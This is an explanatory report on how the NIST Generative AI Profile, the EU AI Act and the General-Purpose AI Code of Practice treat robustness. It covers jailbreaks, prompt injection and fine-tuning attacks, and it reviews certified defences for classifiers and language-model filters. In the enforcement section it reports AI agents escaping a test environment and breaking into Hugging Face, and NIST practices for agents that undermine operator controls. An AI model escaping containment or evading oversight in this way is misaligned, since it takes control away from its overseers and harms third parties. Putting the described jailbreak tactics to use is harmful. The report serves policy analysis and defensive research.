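# How the NIST Generative AI Profile, the EU AI Act and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treat robustness

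## The three documents and whom they bind

Robustness, in machine learning, is a model's capacity to keep working correctly when its inputs or circumstances change. In the 2010s, researchers studying image classifiers used the word in a narrow, measurable sense, meaning that a small change to a picture should not change its label. Generative models, which write text, make images or operate software at a user's request, made another problem prominent. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests and put filters around them, and some users try to get past both. Whether those protections hold is also a question of robustness, and policy on generative models has mostly focused on it.

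The Generative AI Profile, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in July 2024, is advice. The EU AI Act, also from 2024, is law, and its Article 55 places duties on the developers of the most capable models. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet those duties. They can choose to follow the Code to show that they comply with Article 55.

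### Some basic terms

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from causing harm. Some safeguards are part of the model, such as training that makes it refuse to explain how to build a weapon. Others are external, such as a filter that blocks dangerous questions or answers, or a rule that only vetted customers get access.

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. For example, a user whose question is refused might recast it as a scene in a novel or spread it over twenty innocent-looking messages. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a web page or an email, and a model that reads it while doing a task follows the instruction as if the user had given it. The user may have done nothing wrong and may never notice the attack.

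Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it for many purposes, including training a model to refuse requests, and anyone who has a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can use it to remove the refusals. Red-teaming is testing in which people or other models act as attackers and try to make a model or its safeguards fail. The AI Act uses the broader term "adversarial testing", of which red-teaming is the most common form.

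### The NIST Profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), numbered NIST AI 600-1, is a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide that NIST released in January 2023. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, to write the companion, and NIST did so with input from an open public working group. The profile is for any organisation that develops or uses generative AI, in any sector.

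NIST lists twelve risks in the Profile:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation (confident falsehood)
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias or homogenization
- human-AI configuration, which includes over-reliance on a system
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
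- value chain and component integration

Robustness has no entry of its own. The closest entry is information security, which covers using models for hacking and attacks on the models themselves.

The Profile then suggests more than 200 actions, grouped under the four functions of the parent framework. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers the context and its risks, Measure covers testing and assessment, and Manage covers the response. Most of the actions concern governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure, because the working group confined itself to those topics. NIST conceded that the science of AI measurement and safety was in a "generally immature state", and it left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. Both limit how far the Profile applies in 2026. For example, its finding that language models gave would-be biological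 attackers little more help than a search engine did rests on studies of models from before mid-2024.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. This removed the order behind the Profile but did not change the Profile's legal force, because it had none. In mid-2026 the July 2024 version was still on NIST's web page for the *AI Risk Management Framework*, next to a notice that the parent framework "is being revised". According to the online copy of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from that framework. If NIST applies the instruction to the Profile too, the entries on information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts seem at risk,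 but the entry on information security does not.

NIST has published its newer work on the subject separately from the Profile. In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies released ten practices for developers whose AI agents undermine the operator's controls during training or evaluation without being instructed to (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). These practices are also voluntary.

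Voluntary guidance can gain some legal weight when a legislature cites it in a law. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025, a company that discovers its own violation through internal review can raise a defence if it substantially complies with the Profile or a comparable framework.

### Models and systems in the AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A model is the trained network alone, and a system is the product someone builds by adding components such as an interface, filters or tools. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on OpenAI's models. Most of the Act concerns systems, including Article 15, which covers the robustness of systems in uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring. Chapter V concerns general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can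 build into their products.

Chapter V of the EU AI Act has two tiers of obligations. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also meet the duties in Article 55. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, so the rules apply to an American or Chinese company just as they do to a French one.

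Article 51 places a model in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Since capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model meets this criterion if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use a hundredth of that, 10^23, as the indicative threshold for a model to count as general-purpose at all. A provider whose model meets the criterion must notify the Commission within two weeks, and it can argue that the model nevertheless poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of independent experts, on grounds such as benchmark results or the number of users.

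The extra duties therefore depend on a model's compute and capability, not on the strength of its safeguards. Article 55 covers a frontier model even if it is heavily guarded, and normally excludes a small model that anyone can easily jailbreak. Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who does it will rarely become a provider under Chapter V. The original developer keeps its duties, even if it has published the weights.

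Article 55(1) gives the provider of a model with systemic risk four duties:

- **Evaluation:** evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing.
- **Risk management:** assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources.
- **Incidents:** track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay.
- **Security:** keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately protected against cyberattack.

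The word "robustness" appears in none of the four. It enters by way of the adversarial testing, the mitigations and the incidents.

### What signing the Code does

These duties are short and general, and the Code is meant to add detail. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts in a process open to many stakeholders. It was published on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, each written by a separate group. The Transparency and Copyright chapters relate to Article 53 and concern every provider of a general-purpose model. The Safety and Security chapter relates to Article 55 and concerns only the few companies with models in the upper tier. From here on, "the Code" means the Safety and Security chapter unless another is named.

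The European Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed the Code as an adequate means of demonstrating compliance. According to the Commission, signatories have less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they demonstrated compliance another way. But the Code's statement of objectives specifies that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Even if a signatory follows every measure, the Commission can still find that it breached Article 55.

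A harmonised standard would give a provider more protection than a code. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. Under Article 55(2), a provider that meets one is presumed to comply with the obligations it covers, so the regulator must show otherwise. Providers may rely on a code only until such a standard appears. A provider that neither signs a code nor follows a standard must demonstrate compliance to the Commission by "alternative adequate means". Signing can also help a provider facing a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount.

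The European Commission listed 21 full signatories in September 2026. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are the best known, and Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere and ServiceNow are also among them. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and has to show compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. Meta has not signed, as Soares noted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). DeepSeek and Alibaba are absent too. All of them remain subject to the Act for any model they place on the EU market. (A figure of more than 180 signatories, common in press coverage from August 2026, belongs to a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.)

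### Enforcement since August 2026

Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish breaches until 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, can now request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, as Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission's most severe measures are restricting a model's availability and having it withdrawn from the market. An amending package, the AI Omnibus, has postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 15, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

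Model providers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The staff behind these powers is small. The evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A Scientific Panel of 60 outside experts supports them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

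The AI Office first used its powers in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests for information. One dealt with safety, security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, a Saturday, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's date is more likely to be correct because his firm represents model providers and saw the process firsthand.

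The legal force of the requests is less clear than most coverage implied. Mondaq calls such requests formal and legally binding, but according to Mätzler, these were titled "Simple request for information". When the AI Office supervises AI systems, the recipient of a "simple" request does not have to reply, but can be fined for a wrong or misleading answer. Article 91, which governs requests to model providers, is stricter. In the 2024 text, the provider must supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if it does not. The title alone therefore does not make a reply optional for a model provider.

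Security breaches had already made the safety questions urgent. In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed similar breaches during its own tests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients, the dpa news agency reported on 9 October (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

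On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic another round of questions. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), it also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response, and whether new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

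The Act may not cover the breaches, since they happened during testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* cites legal experts who think the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Office will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. No court has ruled on the official's interpretation, and the companies have an interest in contesting it.

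Punto Informatico calls the requests an investigation, but Virkkunen said in ECO a few weeks later that requests for information always come first and investigations are a possible next step. In late November the Commission was still gathering information. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the Commission to go on to evaluations, fines and market removal where needed. They also complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them.

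| Document | Addressee | Object | Force | Enforcer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Profile (NIST AI 600-1) | Any organisation that develops or uses generative AI | Generative models and the systems built on them | Voluntary guidance | None |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | Model | Binding law, with fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | European Commission, through the AI Office |
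| The Code (Safety and Security chapter) | Signatories with such models | Model, with the safeguards around it | Voluntary to sign; a way to show compliance with Article 55, not conclusive evidence of it | AI Office, which enforces the Act behind it |

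## Robustness as a guarantee about perturbed inputs

The narrow sense of robustness, the one from research on image classifiers, has an exact definition. A classifier f is robust at an input x, within a limit ε, if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

Suppose f is a neural network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, and x is a photograph of a cat. The network receives the photograph as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each primary colour at each pixel, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. The symbol x′ stands for any other list of that length, such as the same photograph with slight changes. The distance between the two lists is written ‖x − x′‖, and ε (epsilon) is the largest distance considered. The label the network gives the photograph is f(x), here "cat". Perturbation robustness at this photograph means that the network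 also gives the label "cat" to every picture within distance ε of it.

Researchers measure the distance in several ways. One is ℓ∞, the largest change to any single number, which they often limit to 8 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Another is ℓ2, the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The definition requires only that the label stay the same. A network that labels the photograph of the cat "dog", and does the same for every nearby picture, is perfectly robust at that photograph. Researchers therefore usually report the share of test images that a network labels both correctly and robustly.

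The guarantee is hard to check because it must hold for every allowed perturbation. With an ℓ∞ limit of 8 steps, each of the 150,528 numbers in the input can take up to 17 values, and nobody can try all the combinations. Evidence for robustness therefore has to come from other methods, and its strength varies a lot.

### Tests, estimates and proofs

The most common evidence of robustness is accuracy under known attacks. For each test image, a tester runs a program that searches for a slightly altered version that the network labels differently, then counts the images for which the search fails. These programs usually use the network's own gradients, which show how to change each pixel value to increase the network's error most. When a search fails, a better program might still succeed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, pointed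 out that stronger attacks had broken most of the defences that researchers had tested only in this way.

A statistical estimate comes from random perturbations. If a tester draws 10,000 of them and the label never changes, failures are probably rare among random perturbations. The estimate is useful for a camera with a dirty lens or poor light, but much less useful against an attacker, who does not choose at random and needs only one perturbation that changes the label.

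A certified guarantee is a proof that no bad picture exists within the limit. Exact methods always determine whether one exists. Conservative methods either prove that the network is safe or reach no conclusion, sometimes even when it is safe. According to Cohen and colleagues, exact methods had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes), and conservative methods had not worked on networks large enough for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories.

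### A worked certificate

Cohen and colleagues got around the size problem with randomised smoothing, a method that never looks inside the network. To label a picture, it makes many copies, adds random noise to each, has the network f label them all, and returns the most common label. The whole procedure is a new, "smoothed" classifier, g. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ (sigma), so a larger σ means grainier copies. Let p be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning label. Then g provably gives the same label to every picture within an ℓ2 distance R of the original, where

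R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326. If σ is 0.5 and f labels 99% of the noisy copies "cat", the certified radius R is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

An attacker who moves the picture by some distance d also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. Nobody knows which pictures f gets wrong, so the proof assumes that they lie wherever they would do the most harm. Even then, the share of copies with the winning label is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations into a probability. In the example, the share starts at 99%, and this lower bound falls to about 91% at a distance of 0.5, 63% at 1 and 50% at 1.16. "Cat" therefore keeps its majority against any change smaller than 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also proved that p and σ alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

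A distance of 1.16 is small. With brightness on a scale of 0 to 1, an attacker limited to this distance can change one number completely, a thousand numbers by about 9 steps out of 255 each, or all 150,528 numbers by less than one step each.

The certificate also promises less than it might seem to:

- It holds for g, and someone may still fool the original network f with a tiny change.
- It holds for one photograph, and the next one needs its own calculation.
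- It covers only ℓ2 distance. A rotated copy of the same photograph can be far outside the radius, although any person would still see a cat.
- It does not rule out that the label was wrong to begin with.

The guarantee is also not quite certain, because the theorem relies on p, which nobody knows exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower bound for p from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph and left up to a 0.1% chance that a stated radius was wrong.

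Smoothing also reduces accuracy. At a radius of 0.5, the best ImageNet classifier was correct and certifiably robust on 49% of photographs, and correct on 67% of unaltered ones. At a radius of 3, the figures were 12% and 44%. More noise makes larger radii possible, but the network then classifies fewer images correctly.

### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

Two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, are publishing a series on these methods called *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. In Part 1, a technical report, ISO/IEC (2021) surveyed statistical, formal and empirical methods. Statistical methods measure performance on data, formal methods aim at a proof, and empirical methods involve trying the system out. In Part 2, ISO/IEC (2023) explained how to choose and apply formal methods, which end in a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. Part 3, on statistical methods,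 was still a draft at the end of April 2026, when ISO/IEC voting on it closed.

In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC (2025) define stability as the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations on input", which puts the definition at the start of this section into words. The draft lists three further properties. Sensitivity allows the output to change, but only within a limit. Relevance concerns whether the parts of the input that influenced the output are sensible. Reachability applies to a network that controls an agent, and concerns whether the agent can reach a given set of states, such as a collision.

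Before testing a system, the developer describes where it will be used, names the perturbations it should withstand, and sets and justifies a threshold. The system counts as robust if its failure rate or its drop in performance is below that threshold. For a text classifier, one suggested test swaps neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, and another adds random web addresses to social-media posts. The output should stay the same in both cases. ISO/IEC acknowledge that the statistical methods that estimate a probability of failure are "not sound", meaning that they cannot give the guarantee that some formal methods can.

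All three parts cover neural networks in general, so they don't exclude language models, but none mentions generative models in its statement of scope. The examples in the draft of Part 3 come from speech recognition, sentiment analysis, heart monitoring and images. The draft recommends statistical tests of output sequences only where the space of outputs is small enough to cover properly. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has 10^50 possible ten-token answers, so no tester could cover them. The series is much better suited to a system with a few fixed outputs, such as a hiring classifier subject to Article 15 of the AI Act.

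### Why the definition does not carry over to a language model

The definition is useful for image classifiers because the distance between two pictures roughly reflects how much their content differs, there is a single output to preserve, and the attacker can make only small changes. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that security problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate with language models, and much of their argument is that these premises no longer hold.

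Text has no obvious measure of distance that tracks meaning. Deleting the last word of "How do I kill a Python process?" turns a question about a computer program into one about a snake. "What stops a script that has hung?" asks much the same thing as the original but shares almost no words with it. If distance is the number of changed words, a model should change its answer after the small edit and keep it after the large one, which is the reverse of what the definition requires.

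Pixel distance is an imperfect measure too, since a photograph of the same cat from another angle can be far away in pixel distance. Rando and colleagues accept this and describe robustness to small pixel changes as necessary but not sufficient for real robustness. In text, robustness to small changes is not even necessary, because changing one word can change the correct answer. A researcher can still count edits and prove a theorem about them. The theorem can cover attacks that add a short string of gibberish to a prompt, but it will not cover an attacker who rephrases the request.

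The assumption that each input has a single output fails more clearly for language models. A classifier gives a photograph one label, whereas a language model can answer a question in thousands of acceptable ways and usually picks one at random. So f(x′) = f(x) can fail even when x′ and x are identical. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), a fair comparison has to involve whole distributions of possible responses. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) gives the example of a model that would have begun its answer with "You". The classifier's definition counts any other first word as a failure, even a harmless one.

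A robustness guarantee could require that the output is never harmful, instead of requiring that it stay the same. Rando and colleagues object that nobody has a formal definition of "harmful". They are responding to the view that this requirement makes the problem easier than image classification, because instructions for building explosives are unacceptable in any context and the defender does not need to work out which context applies. Researchers usually leave the decision to another language model, and many such judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if its content is harmless. Non-experts do little better, since they cannot tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. An attacker can also split a harmful request into questions that are each harmless on their own.

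The limit on the attacker made sense for images because the right label depends on the picture. If someone replaces the cat with a dog and the network labels it "dog", the label is correct, so researchers considered only changes too small to alter the content. In a jailbreak, the harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt was, so the attacker has no reason to stay close to any starting point. They can rewrite the prompt completely or fill it with examples of compliance. An attacker who has the model's weights can also fine-tune the model, which the definition does not cover because it holds the model f fixed and varies only the input x.

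Researchers could impose a limit anyway, for instance by studying only attacks that add a prefix of fixed length. Rando and colleagues favour small, well-defined problems like this for scientific work because progress on them can be measured. They still expect these problems to be hard, since robustness to small pixel changes remains an open problem after a decade of research. Even a solution to the prefix problem would be weak evidence that a deployed chatbot is secure, because its users can type whatever they like.

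### Certificates for filters

The best reply to these objections is to certify the filter instead of the generator. A filter that labels a prompt or an answer "safe" or "unsafe" is a classifier, so the guarantee only has to ensure that this one label stays the same when the input is perturbed. A provider can add such a filter to any model.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) applies the old definition to filters almost unchanged. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. The paper counts a filter as robust if its verdict is the same with and without the documents, and measures this by the "flip rate", the share of cases in which the verdict changes. Because a filter can be consistently wrong, the paper also separates flips that correct a mistake from flips that introduce one. The flip rate is measured on a set of examples, so it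 is not a guarantee.

Certifying a filter restores the single output, but it does not supply a distance that tracks meaning or stop an attacker from writing a completely new prompt. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes how sensitive filters are to the phrasing of the answers they judge, even without an attack. If a filter misses a harmful answer because of unusual wording, a certificate based on counting edits would only prove that the filter still misses it after a few more edits.

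### Recent certificates for language models

Several groups have adapted smoothing to prompts. SmoothLLM, an early example, changes random characters in copies of a prompt, runs the model on each copy and combines the responses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested this assumption on GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients, and PAIR, an attack that works through the meaning of the prompt. The success rate fell exponentially as more characters changed but did not drop abruptly to zero, so the assumption rarely holds in practice. The paper instead assumes only that the attack fails with at least a stated probability. This is more realistic, but the probability comes from experiments with known attacks, so the guarantee would not cover an attack that tolerates changed characters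 better.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) hides tokens instead of altering characters. The method leaves the developer's instructions intact and makes many copies of the user's prompt, each with all but k of its N tokens hidden at random. A classifier built from the model labels each copy "refuse" or "comply", and the majority label determines the outcome. Since ordinary models are bad at judging prompts with many hidden tokens, the method also fine-tunes the model on such prompts.

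The guarantee depends on how many copies hide everything the attacker changed. If the attacker changes R tokens, the share of copies that contain none of them is

P = C(N − R, k) / C(N, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The attack cannot affect these copies. In the worst case all the others switch sides, and the majority verdict loses a share of 1 − P. Take a prompt of 100 tokens with 10 visible in each copy, and suppose that 99% of the copies lead to a refusal. The refusals keep their majority as long as P is above 0.51, which allows the attacker to change six tokens. If 50 tokens are visible instead, a single changed token appears in half of the copies, and the guarantee disappears. The defender has to choose between a model that sees enough of the prompt to judge it and a certificate that covers more than a few tokens.

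Cheng and colleagues give a looser condition, which seems to be a mistake. They require the majority verdict to lead the other by more than 1 − 2P, but the worst case above requires a lead of more than 2 − 2P. In the same example, their condition would certify 35 changed tokens. But 99% of the copies would then contain at least one changed token, and nothing in the argument prevents the classifier's verdict from changing on all of them. Radii from this formula are too large unless some further assumption limits the classifier. Cheng and colleagues also call the certificate deterministic, although they estimate the vote from a sample, usually with a 0.1% chance of error.

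Their experimental results do not depend on the formula. On Llama-3, an open model from Meta, the defence cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. The model's usefulness on harmless requests was 94.1%, compared with 74.3% under defences that alter characters. These are good results, but they show accuracy under known attacks, the kind of evidence certificates were meant to improve on. Smoothing may at least be easy to deploy. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents a version that needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so developers could apply it to closed models.

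In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) analyse a filter's internal representations of prompts instead of measuring distance between texts. A filter converts each prompt into a long list of numbers, its representation, and the last step turns that list into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained three filters to detect toxic text, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 10,000 toxic examples through each filter, drew boxes around the resulting representations, and checked whether every point inside a box would score above the filter's threshold.

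This check is exact and fast because the last step is a weighted sum, which takes its lowest value at a corner of the box. For example, suppose a representation has two numbers, the first between 1 and 3 with weight 2, and the second between 0 and 4 with weight −1. The lowest weighted sum is 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2. Suppose the filter then adds a constant of 1, giving −1, which converts to a score of 0.27. If the threshold is 0.5, this score is below it, so the box contains at least one point that the filter would pass as harmless.

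Kezins and colleagues found such a hole in every box they tested, for all three filters and at both thresholds. They also fitted bell-shaped clusters to the representations and calculated how much of the harmful region each filter would catch. At the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms, certified coverage was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT. BERT reached 100% only at a threshold low enough to catch every toxic example in the evaluation set.

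The holes are weaker evidence of insecurity than they seem. A point in a box is a list of numbers, and there may be no prompt that produces it. Kezins and colleagues could not convert the points back into text, so they had no jailbreaks to show. The boxes also fit the largest model poorly. The single box for Llama-3.1-8B contained only 23% of the toxic examples held back for testing, so even if it had passed, the certificate would not have applied to the rest. The proof starts at the last step of the network, so it does not show that a new toxic prompt will end up inside the box.

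*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) offers a certificate that applies to generated text, but it covers tampering with a model's training data and does not protect against a hostile prompt. It builds on a method that trains many models on separate portions of the data and combines their votes. Each altered example can corrupt only one model, so it can cut the leading choice's margin by at most two votes. If one choice has 60 votes and the runner-up has 39, ten altered examples cannot change the outcome. The paper extends this method to text by certifying that particular harmful outputs do not win the vote, for single tokens, phrases and conversations. This suits a text generator much better than requiring the output to stay the same.

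### Guarantees in the Code

Measure 5.1 of the Code, on safety mitigations, allows for guarantees. It requires signatories to implement mitigations that are appropriate, which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. This requirement concerns safeguards and the people trying to defeat them, and it does not mention a distance or a limit ε.

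Eight examples of mitigations follow, and the sixth is "techniques that provide high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees concerning the model's behaviour". A signatory can omit it and rely on others in the list, such as filters, refusal training or staged access. The measure does not specify how high the assurance should be or what the guarantee should cover. A certificate for a filter might not qualify, since the wording refers to the model's behaviour. The example could become more important later because, under the Code's first recital, appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art. If someone developed a practical guarantee for generative models, a signatory might need a good reason not to use it.

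## What Article 15 requires of high-risk systems

The AI Act makes robustness a legal requirement for systems in high-risk uses, but not for general-purpose models. Under Article 15, a high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, does not mention robustness, but it requires "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to find and reduce systemic risks.

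Article 15 requires the system itself to be robust, so a provider that tests its system and finds it fragile has not complied until it fixes the system. The testing clause in Article 55 requires the provider to run and record tests, and a provider can satisfy it even if the model fails many of them. Those failures then come under the separate duty to mitigate systemic risks, which covers only large-scale harms.

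### The five paragraphs

Paragraph 1 of the official text, on the European Commission's page *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. A system that passes its tests at launch but deteriorates a year later therefore breaches paragraph 1. The paragraph gives no figure for an "appropriate" level, which under Article 8 depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art.

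Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Paragraph 3 doesn't mention robustness, but Article 13 requires the instructions to also give the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that users can expect, along with any known circumstances that could affect them.

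Paragraph 4 mainly covers failures that occur without an attacker. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, especially those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Providers may use redundancy, such as a backup or a fail-safe plan. This works well when a server crashes but less well when a language model misreads a document, because a second copy of the model will probably misread it too. A different model or a human reader would be a better backup.

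For systems that continue to learn after release, the same paragraph requires providers to eliminate the risk of biased feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible. For example, if a hiring tool learns from employers' decisions, and the employers choose from shortlists that the tool drew up, a bias in the first shortlists can feed into later ones. The rule does not apply to a tool whose model has fixed weights, but paragraph 1 still requires consistent performance if the provider switches to a newer model.

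Paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for these problems:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data
- model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a pre-trained component used in training
- adversarial examples or model evasion, which the Act describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake"
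- confidentiality attacks, such as extracting personal data that the model memorised in training
- model flaws, meaning weaknesses in the model itself

Article 15 does not name jailbreaks or prompt injection. Both can fit the third item, since the Act sets no limit on how far the attacker's input may differ from a normal one. But paragraph 5 concerns attacks by "unauthorised third parties", which makes it a poor fit for jailbreaks, where the attacker is usually the user. If a recruiter with a licence for a hiring tool uses a jailbreak to make it rank candidates by age, the paragraph may not apply, because the recruiter is an authorised user. A job applicant who uses prompt injection, by hiding instructions in a CV, does seem to be an unauthorised third party, because nobody authorised the applicant to direct the tool.

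### When Article 15 applies

Article 15 was due to apply to hiring tools from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices. The legislators blamed late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

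Systems on the market before these dates generally do not have to comply unless their design changes significantly. According to the European Parliament and Council, the exemption extends to later units of the same type and model. A company that releases a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it without meeting Article 15. However, a tool that runs on someone else's hosted model rarely stays the same for long, because model providers retire old versions. The recital on this exemption does not mention replacing the underlying model, but if the model ranks the applicants, replacing it probably counts as a significant change.

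The Omnibus also restates that a system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. This applies only to the extent that the system's declaration under that law covers those cybersecurity requirements. The rule does not apply to accuracy or robustness.

### The supporting standards

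Harmonised standards are meant to turn Article 15 into requirements engineers can follow. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing them in a joint committee, JTC 21. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate subjects for these standards.

The cybersecurity draft is the most advanced of the three. In May 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* went to enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. Publication was planned for January 2027. The draft explicitly covers generative models. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, much as research on image classifiers does, and has separate terms for attacks on systems that follow instructions. Direct prompt injection, in which the attacker gives the system instructions through its normal input, would include many jailbreaks.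 Indirect prompt injection covers hidden instructions like those in the applicant's CV.

The draft treats poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws at length, with separate clauses on prevention, detection and response, but has only about a page on threats specific to generative models. CEN-CENELEC say the measures do not guarantee protection against every attack. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use another and justify the choice in its technical documentation. Following the standard would therefore be good evidence that a provider had looked for known attacks and responded in proportion, but weak evidence that its system would withstand a new one.

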